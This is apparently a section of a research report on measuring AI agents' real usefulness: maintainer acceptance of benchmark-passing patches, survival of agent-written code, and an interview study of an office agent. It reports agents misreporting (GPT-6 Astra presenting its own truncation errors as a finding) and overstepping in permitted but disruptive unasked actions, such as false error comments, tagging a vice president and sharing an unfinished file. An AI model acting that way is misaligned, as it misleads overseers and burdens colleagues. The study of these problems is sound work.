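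The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, one per task, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
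| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The function worked correctly, but the agent wrote its own code to count visible characters even though stdlib already had a function for that. The agent's code also checked whether the count was zero right after setting it to one more than the number of breaks in the text, so the check could never succeed. Users would notice neither problem, but maintainers would have a second piece of counting code to look after.

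METR estimated that this change needed 15 minutes of work before it could be merged. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that had passed their tests. A developer would have needed about 78 minutes to do a typical task from scratch, so even a change that needed 42 minutes of repairs would save time if instructing the agent and reviewing its work took less than 36 minutes.

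METR describes these estimates as very rough. The people who made them knew that an agent had written the code, and they didn't maintain either project. They could also compare the agent's code with the finished human version, whereas a maintainer would first have to work out what was wrong.

### Blind review with a human baseline

The larger study, published in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Five models produced the code, the oldest an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

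METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. It told the maintainers that people had written some of the code, but not which parts. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one problem.

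Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rate by the human one:

**34% ÷ 68% = 50%**

Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 changes are good enough to merge. If maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, they will accept 34. Dividing 34 by 0.68 gives the original 50.

The correction overstates the number of good changes if maintainers sometimes accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only 41 of the 100 changes were good. The humans also had an advantage because they could revise their changes in response to reviews before the projects merged them, while the agents had one attempt.

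The agents' average success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, or 24.2 points lower after the correction. These two gaps are enough to calculate the approximate average success rates.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before correction | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| After correction | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

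Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the changes that had passed the tests, or 58% after the correction. METR itself says that roughly half would not be merged, even after the correction.

The size of the gap is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because that figure treats the 68% acceptance rate for human changes as exact. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, we can't tell whether the project has high standards or that maintainer does.

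METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and eight minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. METR cautions that these estimates are less stable than those in the earlier research that introduced the method, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrower range of lengths.

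### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each refusal. One was poor code quality, meaning that the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The duplicated counting function in stdlib is an example from the earlier study.

Other changes passed the tests without properly solving the problem. A task from Hypothesis in the earlier study shows how this can happen. The agent had to make the tool generate sample data for a type alias, which is a programmer's own name for a kind of data. Its short change handled ordinary aliases but ignored any custom rules users had registered for generating the data. The agent failed because the human developer had written two tests for custom rules. Without those tests, the same change would have passed, and only a reviewer could have caught the mistake.

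The maintainers' remaining reason for refusing a change was that it solved the problem but broke something else. In an invented example, an agent corrects a date by changing the format a function returns it in. Another part of the program relies on the old format to sort records, so it now puts them in the wrong order. The pass-to-pass tests will catch this only if someone has already written a test for the sorting.

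The mix of reasons for refusal varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably lower than the Anthropic models'.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate was growing. Test scores rose faster by 9.6 points a year, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

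### Conditions that helped or hurt the agents

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. It thinks better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems, and human contributors can usually fix and resubmit a refused change. Because the study used old versions of the projects, the maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on every pull request.

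Some conditions favored the agents. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four test-passing changes in the earlier study. It also deleted debugging files the agents had left behind. At a real project, a maintainer would have to notice those files and delete them or ask for their removal. This takes little work each time, but METR's results exclude it.

Blinding matters because maintainers also refuse agents' code for reasons other than its quality. Raskin and colleagues studied pull requests labeled as slop and found that maintainers had refused some on principle, or giving no reason except that the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 bug fixes submitted by five coding agents and traces failures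 to merge to failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also to timing and workflow. A project's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the agents' code is.

### Models from 2026

The newest model in METR's blind review came out in September 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that AI capabilities double every three to six months and that even a tenfold gap can close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

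FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is the closest comparison for newer models. Cognition says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also set the criteria for a mergeable change, including its tests, its style and whether it stays within the scope of the task. Cognition grades each agent's change with tests and these written criteria, and the maintainers don't review the changes themselves.

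Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points. Opus 5.5 must therefore have met all the blocking criteria at least 45.5% of the time. One type of criterion checks whether the agent finds and fixes every occurrence of a bug when the instructions mention only one.

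These scores depend heavily on the standard. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version, which had easier tasks and fewer blocking criteria. For 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, in some cases because Cognition's audits found flaws in the original. Some merged human code might therefore fail too, but Cognition's results table covers only models, so it has no human baseline to compare with METR's 68%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in presenting agentic programming as an unsolved problem.

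*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a colleague who read only the conclusion could have passed the mistake on.

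*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on the tasks tested. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing tasks that agents can do makes their average on the remaining tasks look worse than their record on the work as a whole.

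### The Remote Labor Index

Human acceptance can also be the success criterion outside programming. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer received, and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

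Evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least two of three evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards.

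In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. One video that was supposed to run for eight minutes lasted eight seconds. Failures like these are obvious, so the client needs little time to find them.

The rate then rose quickly, to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3% with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the increase up to Fable 5 came from giving the agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until that agent was satisfied or the budget ran out. The agents in METR's review had no such chance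 to revise their work.

By the rule in the previous section, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time saves effort on an 11.5-hour project if checking takes less than about 4 hours 45 minutes. Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average, but they had a professional's version to compare with, which a real client wouldn't have.

Checking may also become harder as the work improves. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The evaluators must have done better than chance, because a majority of three such people would accept fewer than 0.3% of projects. Still, their 2025 agreement rate is weak evidence of how well evaluators agree when two in five projects succeed.

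The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge, after adjusting it to match human decisions about older AI models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws, and a builder or architect might have been the first to open the 3D model.

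### Accepted on the day of delivery

Reviewers can assess only what they are shown. In the supplier report example from the first section, the maintainer read the agent's change and accepted it. A blind reviewer would have accepted it too, because nothing in the code showed that the payments clerk relied on the duplicate rows.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the Remote Labor Index projects that required working in a team or dealing with the client during the job, partly because these are difficult to standardize. In the benchmark, nobody has to use the finished work afterwards, so a drawing that is hard to edit can count as equal to one that is easy to edit.

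Acceptance rates, like METR's timing experiments, leave out the reviewer's time. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves, but its published results don't include either figure.

METR used private copies of the projects, so no accepted change reached users and no maintainer had to repair one later. Measuring that repair work requires a record of what happens to agents' code after a project merges it.

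## What happens to agents' code after it is accepted

Researchers can use a project's public history to follow an accepted change for months and count how often someone edits, removes or fixes it. Most of the studies use AIDev, a public dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. AIDev also contains about 6,600 pull requests by people, which serve as a baseline.

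The studies disagree about whether agents' code needs more repair than human code, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count.

### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

Several of the studies use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counts a line of code as surviving from when a project merges it until a later commit changes or deletes it.

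| Month after merging | Human lines still unmodified | Modified that month | Agent lines still unmodified | Modified that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| 2 | 800 | 160 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| 3 | 640 | 128 (20%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Each percentage is a hazard, the share of surviving lines that developers modify in a given month. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for human-written lines, here 10% ÷ 20% = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer than human-written ones.

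Of the 810 agent lines that survived two months, only 500 are counted in the third. The project had merged the other 310 so recently that the data ends before their third month. Analysts call these lines censored and count them only for the first two months. Assuming that all 310 survived the third month would have lowered the hazard from 10% (50 of 500) to 6% (50 of 810) and made the agents' code look more durable than it was.

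In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of human lines had survived, but the agents' lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them. When Xia and Miller compared lines within the same project, allowing for their age and the type of file, the hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). The data are therefore compatible with agents' code lasting somewhat longer or shorter than human code, or equally long.

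### A similar rate of change but more bug fixes

Developers also change code to add features or tidy it up, so the overall rate is a poor measure of repair. Xia and Miller therefore classified the purpose of each later commit. For corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, the hazard ratio was 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per 1,000.

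In the accounting from the first section, repairs after merging belong to R, and the rate for human code is an estimate of R₀. A ratio of 1.49 would make R − R₀ positive, but line counts don't measure how many hours the repairs take, since thirteen lines could take a minute to fix or a week to track down.

The rate of change also differed greatly between projects. Agents' code fared worse relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with the hazard ratio about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects, so a manager couldn't use them to predict how much rework agents would cause in a particular project.

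In *Who Finishes the Job?*, researchers at Deakin University looked for repairs more directly, by searching for later pull requests that the AIDev dataset classifies as fixes and that edited a file the original pull request had also edited. Two people and a language model then judged whether each one fixed the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 1,032 had a possible fix within 30 days but only 203 had a verified one, so counting every possible fix would have overstated the repairs about fivefold.

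While both groups were active, 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Pull requests that had taken many commits were more likely to need fixing after merging, so a high commit count may be a useful warning.

### Evidence against extra repair

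*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found no agent with a measurably higher maintenance burden per line than human contributors. Projects reverted (undid) 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

Kraishan measured the burden by dividing the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file by the number of lines the pull request changed. This makes large pull requests look less burdensome. Three later commits is 6 per 100 lines for a 50-line change, but 0.6 for a 500-line change. The median human pull request changed 52 lines and scored 5.3, while Claude Code's changed 495 lines and scored 0.5. The difference in size could explain nearly all of that gap.

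The revert rates for human and Codex pull requests come from partly different projects. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, and those projects supplied 9,750 agent pull requests in total. But Kraishan's revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects, which may revert changes less often regardless of who wrote them. Kraishan also identified reverts by their commit messages, and so would have missed bad changes that developers rewrote without saying so.

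A much larger study, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), looked at the commit just before each human bug fix in the same file. Agents made these commits less often than their share of all commits would predict, the opposite of what we would expect if their code caused more bugs. The ratio of actual to predicted commits was 0.33 for Claude Code, so if it had made 30% of a project's commits, it would have made only about 10% of those just before human bug fixes. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents. The study counted only fixes by people, so it would miss bugs that agents introduced and then fixed themselves.

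By contrast, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that symbols, such as named functions, disappeared after a median of 3 days when agents introduced them and 34 days when humans did. Those medians appear to cover only the symbols that someone removed. If so, they leave out the great majority that lasted, a mistake that survival analysis avoids.

### The same code analyzed 88 ways

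Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's first study found that agents' code lasted longer than human code (hazard ratio 0.83) when each pull request had equal weight, but the difference wasn't significant when each line had equal weight. In November they returned to the same data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to find out how much the result depends on such choices. The data consist of 854,139 lines that agents and people added to 215 projects, which the researchers followed until the end of 2025.

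They varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line when it moves
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to identify a bug fix
- whether to compare code across all projects or only within the same one
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it

Combining the choices that affect survival gave 88 analyses. Half were for Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, and half were for the other four agents, which Rahman and his co-authors call human-supervised because a developer directs their work.

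Some measurement choices turned out to be mistakes. One common method tracks a line by its number in the file, so it can record a modification when someone inserts text above that line. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the modifications this method reported were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that tracks the line itself.

Including automatically generated files was just as misleading, because it made agents' code look far more durable than human code. About 205,000 of the lines were third-party code or the output of other programs, and 96% of these were in human pull requests. Projects regenerate such files in bulk, which modifies every line at once. The hazard ratio for both groups of agents was about 0.4 with these files included and about 0.9 without them.

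Other choices are all defensible but answer different questions. The table shows their effect on Devin's hazard ratio, with generated files excluded.

| How the researchers compared Devin's code with human code | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each line counts equally | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts equally | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts equally | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
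| Each line counts equally, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line counts equally, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |
| Each line counts equally, only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

A single pull request accounts for much of the movement. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had modified only 4.8% of those lines by the end. If each line counts equally, that pull request outweighs hundreds of small ones that developers modified much more often. The eight-month rule has a similar effect because it happens to exclude the same pull request.

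### Why lines from one project belong together

A team that reformats its code may modify thousands of lines in one commit. Suppose Devin has written 1,000 lines in each of ten projects, and six of those projects run a formatting tool that changes every line. Developers have then modified 6,000 of the 10,000 lines, or 60%. Only ten independent decisions took place, so the confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%. An analyst who treats the lines as 10,000 independent observations will wrongly calculate an interval from 59% to 61%.

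The real data contain smaller cases of this. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. An analysis that treats lines as independent would count this commit as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

Statisticians deal with this by clustering, which means calculating the uncertainty from differences between groups, here projects, instead of between individual lines. When Rahman and colleagues did this for Devin, the standard error became nearly 50 times as large. Clustering left the estimate in the first row of the table at 0.90, but the interval of 0.88 to 0.91 around it had come from treating lines as independent.

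In 22 analyses, the researchers compared Devin's code with human code across all the projects. Developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner in 15 of these when the researchers treated lines as independent, but in only three when they clustered the lines by project. The researchers also shuffled the "Devin" and "human" labels on the pull requests 500 times, so that any difference between the two groups was due to chance. They got three or more such results in 35% of the shuffles.

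The other 22 analyses compared Devin's code only with human code in the same project, and none found a difference. But just 31 projects contained both, and with so few, the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if developers modified Devin's code at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. Devin's code could need twice as much attention as human code without these analyses showing it. (Clustering also affects how much data an organization needs for its own measurements.)

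For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but seldom its direction. With clustering, their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses and was modified sooner in one. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42. Because the analyses all reuse the same lines of code, these 42 results count as a single finding that holds up well. That finding comes mostly from Copilot, whose code had a hazard ratio of 0.65 compared with human code in the same projects. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1.

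Copilot's code may have lasted because developers gave it easier or more self-contained tasks. The supervised agents added more new files and test files, which developers tend to leave alone, but adjusting for this made little difference. The researchers had no data on the tasks. Projects had already rejected many of the agents' weaker changes, so the results describe only code that passed review.

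### What counts as a bug fix

Rahman and his co-authors also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither result was statistically significant. Keyword rules easily mislabel commits. For example, they labeled the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines a bug fix because its message begins with "fix:". After the researchers corrected for the language models' errors, about a quarter of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, as were about a quarter of those that modified people's code.

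This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but doesn't overturn it. Their rules agreed with a person's labels on 100 commits far better than Rahman and his co-authors' keywords did on 618, and Xia and Miller used a language model for the unclear cases. Their data run to May 2026, so they include newer agents. The Deakin study used a different method and also found more fixes to agents' code. Agents' code probably needed somewhat more repair than human code in the same projects, but both intervals start just above 1, and the absolute difference is little more than one line or one pull request in a hundred.

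### What it means when code survives

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by humans from the same 100 projects. In the first month, developers made about half as many commits to the agents' files as to the human files. Over the whole study, the agents' files received 181 bug-fixing commits (0.36 per file) and the human files received 284 (0.56 per file).

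The obvious explanation is that the agents' files had fewer faults. Sawada and colleagues also mention that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or that nobody may be using some of the files. The record can't distinguish between these explanations, because in each case it shows only that nobody touched the file.

If developers are avoiding a file, there may be hidden work elsewhere. A programmer who doesn't understand an agent's function might write a second one beside it, leaving two functions to maintain. The first would still survive, which would count in the agent's favor in a survival analysis. To learn why code survived, researchers would need to check whether the program ever runs it and ask developers why they left it alone.

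Of the later commits to agents' files, 21.8% added features, compared with 15.1% for humans' files. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' code may have left out things the project needed. But people also extend code because it is useful and easy to build on, so a later modification isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Survival also doesn't measure the extra work that code creates elsewhere in the organization. In the supplier report example, the maintainer's reversal would appear as a modification three weeks after the merge. If the maintainer had never reversed the change, every line would have survived while the payments clerk lost a morning every month.

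### Who does the later work

Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the later commits to files created by agents. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified lines written by agents. But in *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it, while people opened 27.4%. Counting by line, Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the modifications to lines written by agents.

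Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers identify an agent. Codex's commits appear under its user's account, so counting commits by account credits its work to that user. Sawada and colleagues left Codex out for this reason, but Rahman and colleagues included it. The Deakin researchers could recognize Codex's fixes because they looked at pull requests, which AIDev labels by agent.

That can't explain the results for Devin, which has its own user account. Devin made 72.7% of the verified fixes to its own merged changes, but Rahman and colleagues found that agents opened only 25.5% of the pull requests that modified Devin's code within 30 days. The figures probably differ because fixes are a small part of later work. Devin may fix most of its own bugs while people do nearly everything else. Devin also modified its own code after a median of 2.8 days. In 14 of 20 cases the researchers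 examined, it was continuing the original task or moving on to the next in a series, so some of its "maintenance" was work it hadn't finished before the merge.

In the projects Xia and Miller studied, when agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit the next month was corrective were about 9% higher. This correlation may not be causal, since teams in a hurry might both use agents more and make more mistakes.

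The project's history also credits a fix to the account that opened it, without showing who else worked on it or for how long. Before Devin could fix a bug, someone may have had to notice it, trace it to Devin's change and describe it. Someone may then have reviewed the fix.

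## An AI agent placed in more than 20 office teams

Interviews can uncover work that doesn't appear in a project's history. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at a large technology company about an AI agent in their group chats. Much of the trouble the staff described came from actions the agent was permitted to take.

### What the agent did unasked

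The agent, which the researchers call Team Agent, had its own account. A team could give it the same access as a human colleague to chats, documents, code and the bug tracker. People could tag it in a message to request something, but it also acted without being asked. It could file a bug after a chat about a fault, schedule a meeting, turn a brainstorming session into a project document, or warn that new work departed from an earlier design decision. It could also send people private feedback on how they talked to one another.

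Much of this is articulation work, and the developers hoped the agent would relieve teams of some of it. They also gave it a wide range of behaviors, partly to see how people would react. Similar products are already on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins selected Slack channels as a team member, remembers what it reads there and can plan tasks for later.

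Every member of a team signed a consent form before Team Agent joined. An administrator chose which folders the agent could open, and a team could list the people who had agreed to receive private messages from it. Adding "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug report stopped the agent from reading it.

Over five months, Team Agent gave more than 11,000 responses in over 20 teams. If all the teams had used it throughout, that would be about five responses per team each working day. Qadri and colleagues don't report how many of the responses were unprompted.

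Three of the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for 45 minutes on average. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. The researchers asked each person to describe a time when the agent had helped and a time when it had harmed the team.

### Permitted actions that made work for others

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. When two versions of a document differed, it often left comments flagging the difference as an error, although the team had just revised the text. One participant recalled developers arriving to find notifications about a batch of these comments. They had to leave their work, open the documents and confirm that nothing was wrong, which "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

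An activity count would include the comments as problems found, and might also include them as problems resolved once the developers had dismissed them. If 12 developers each lost 15 minutes, the team would have spent three hours on comments that took the agent almost no time to write, and nobody would have recorded that the agent caused the extra work.

In another team, the agent tagged the vice president in 16 engineering bugs. A vice president doesn't normally fix bugs, so the tags didn't help get them fixed, though an activity count would show 16 bugs brought to a named person's attention. Qadri and colleagues describe the result only as noise and don't say who dealt with it. The vice president would have received 16 irrelevant notifications, and somebody may have had to remove the tags and find the right engineers.

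The documents that Team Agent made from brainstorming sessions created less work at first, because people ignored them. One participant described "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read". Counting how many documents people open would reveal this problem, since a count of documents created would rise even if nobody read them. The extra work may come later, when someone searching the folder has to figure out which documents the team uses. The agent could add to the confusion, since it routinely cited old or speculative notes as though they were settled decisions.

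Team Agent also interrupted lively discussions to propose meetings. In one case, a participant's colleagues were only sharing their views and were happy to continue in the chat. The interruption would appear in an activity count as an offer to schedule a meeting, perhaps even as a disagreement the agent had helped settle. The people involved had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted, which another participant described as an awkward social obligation. If they had accepted out of politeness, they would have lost half an hour and the agent's record would have looked even better.

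Some responses delay help by keeping other people from responding. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent sometimes reacted first. One participant said that colleagues then assumed somebody was handling the problem and stayed silent, and the agent didn't help either. A dashboard would show a very fast response, but the person with the problem had to notice that no help was coming and ask again.

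The same participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was going well. Team Agent promptly posted a link to it. The agent had access to the file, and the link was correct and relevant, but the participant had to explain that the poster wasn't ready for anyone to see. Stricter folder permissions would not have fully solved this, because people often share a folder before they are ready to discuss everything in it.

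When the agent made a mistake in a shared document, such as a series of edits that each led to more, the software gave people no easy way to identify and undo only the agent's changes. Agents made comparable mistakes in the simulated workplace of *CoworkerBench* (2026), where some changed other people's work without their agreement.

Researchers do use activity counts to study AI at work. In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, Counts (2026) analyzed Microsoft 365 logs from several large companies. Among people who used an AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, adoption was associated with 21.2% more actions in productivity applications such as Word and 7.1% more in communication applications. Employees took these actions themselves, and the extra ones may well have been useful. But the count doesn't show whether they were, because an unread document adds as much to it as one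 the whole team relies on.

### Watching the agent and avoiding it

Participants limited the trouble in several ways. One ignored Team Agent from early on, after learning "not to trust it". Another felt obliged to watch everything it did, which adds to V, the work of supervision. One team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct mistakes before they reached anyone outside the team.

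Several participants thought that an agent should earn the freedom to act unasked, as junior employees do when they handle easy tasks well. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents this way. This design would probably have prevented some of the early incidents, but success at one kind of task may be poor evidence of ability at another. One participant pointed out that an agent can be excellent at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong", a combination that is unusual in people. A team would therefore have to test the agent separately on filing bugs, contacting executives and joining discussions.

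Some people moved their conversations to places the agent couldn't see, and one participant's team took sensitive discussions about hiring into side channels. Teams could use the same copy of the agent, with a shared memory, in a small leaders' chat and in much larger ones, and participants feared it would repeat private information to the wrong audience. The developers had already stopped the agent from using one-on-one conversations in group chats, but this also prevented it from acting on useful background someone had given it in private.

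Other people left because they felt watched. Team Agent missed the sarcasm in a joke and privately criticized the joke's tone. One participant who knew of such messages felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid a complaint. Another had wanted the team's chat to be a place for candid talk and said the agent had undermined this. That participant moved to a private chat to keep some autonomy.

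A side channel can be a sensible workaround, since hiring decisions shouldn't reach the whole team, but it can also create work. Someone has to pass on what the private group decided, and colleagues outside it may act on old information. The agent's summaries will also leave out the discussion, so anyone who relies on them to catch up will get an incomplete account.

An organization could look for this withdrawal without reading any messages, by counting how many messages people send in channels that include the agent and how many new channels leave it out. If the first number falls and the second rises after the agent arrives, people may be avoiding it. One participant suspected that the team was using its chat less, but Qadri and colleagues did not measure this.

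A quieter channel could mean that Team Agent was succeeding, since its job included moving long discussions out of group chats, or that a project had ended. Comparing the team with similar teams that don't have the agent would help rule out the end of a project, and asking people why they had moved their discussions would help show whether the agent was succeeding.

People may also seek privacy from one another. *CHOIR* (2025) studied a chatbot that gave university research labs access to their shared knowledge. Students looked for private channels to avoid being judged or disturbing others, and a more accurate chatbot would not have removed either reason.

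Companies have an incentive to discourage side channels because an agent can use only the information it can read. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) reports growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect what they say. If a company bans private channels, people may discuss sensitive matters by phone instead, which leaves even less of a record. Channel counts would then look normal even though people were still moving conversations to where the agent can't read them.

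### What users gained

The participant who described the developers' lost morning also called Team Agent a "lifesaver". Participants used it to track changing projects, handle administrative tasks and find connections between related work.

One participant had posted a design document in a busy chat, where nobody responded. A month later, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. The agent supplied that one, and the lead approved it. The same participant was also glad when the agent sent a private message saying that a piece of work no longer matched the team's plan. A warning like this can prevent rework, which would make R − R₀ negative.

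The agent also sent a message that persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to move to a side thread. If even a tenth of the members had been reading, the message would have spared 150 people further interruptions. In another case, the agent found a fault in a way that a participant thought no human would have tried.

Activity counts don't measure these gains or the extra work an agent creates. Finding the lost design document and posting an unwanted emoji would each count as one response. Sorting responses by type wouldn't fix this, because the participant with the design document appreciated the agent's suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting, while others resented the same kind of suggestion. Whether it saved time depended on whether the discussion was making progress without a meeting.

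People were divided in the same way over private feedback. When an engineering lead used a team-wide channel to tell Team Agent to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such criticism be given in private. One participant was impressed and thought this encouraged good behavior. Another was alarmed by the private message about the sarcastic joke.

Attitudes also depended on how the agent was introduced. People who had chosen to experiment with it were patient with its mistakes, while one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented its interruptions. Another didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive private messages, although the agent was supposed to send them only to people on the approved list. The administrator may have set up the list without explaining it, in which case the agent's settings would show consent that the recipient didn't know about.

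### Kinds of cost, not totals

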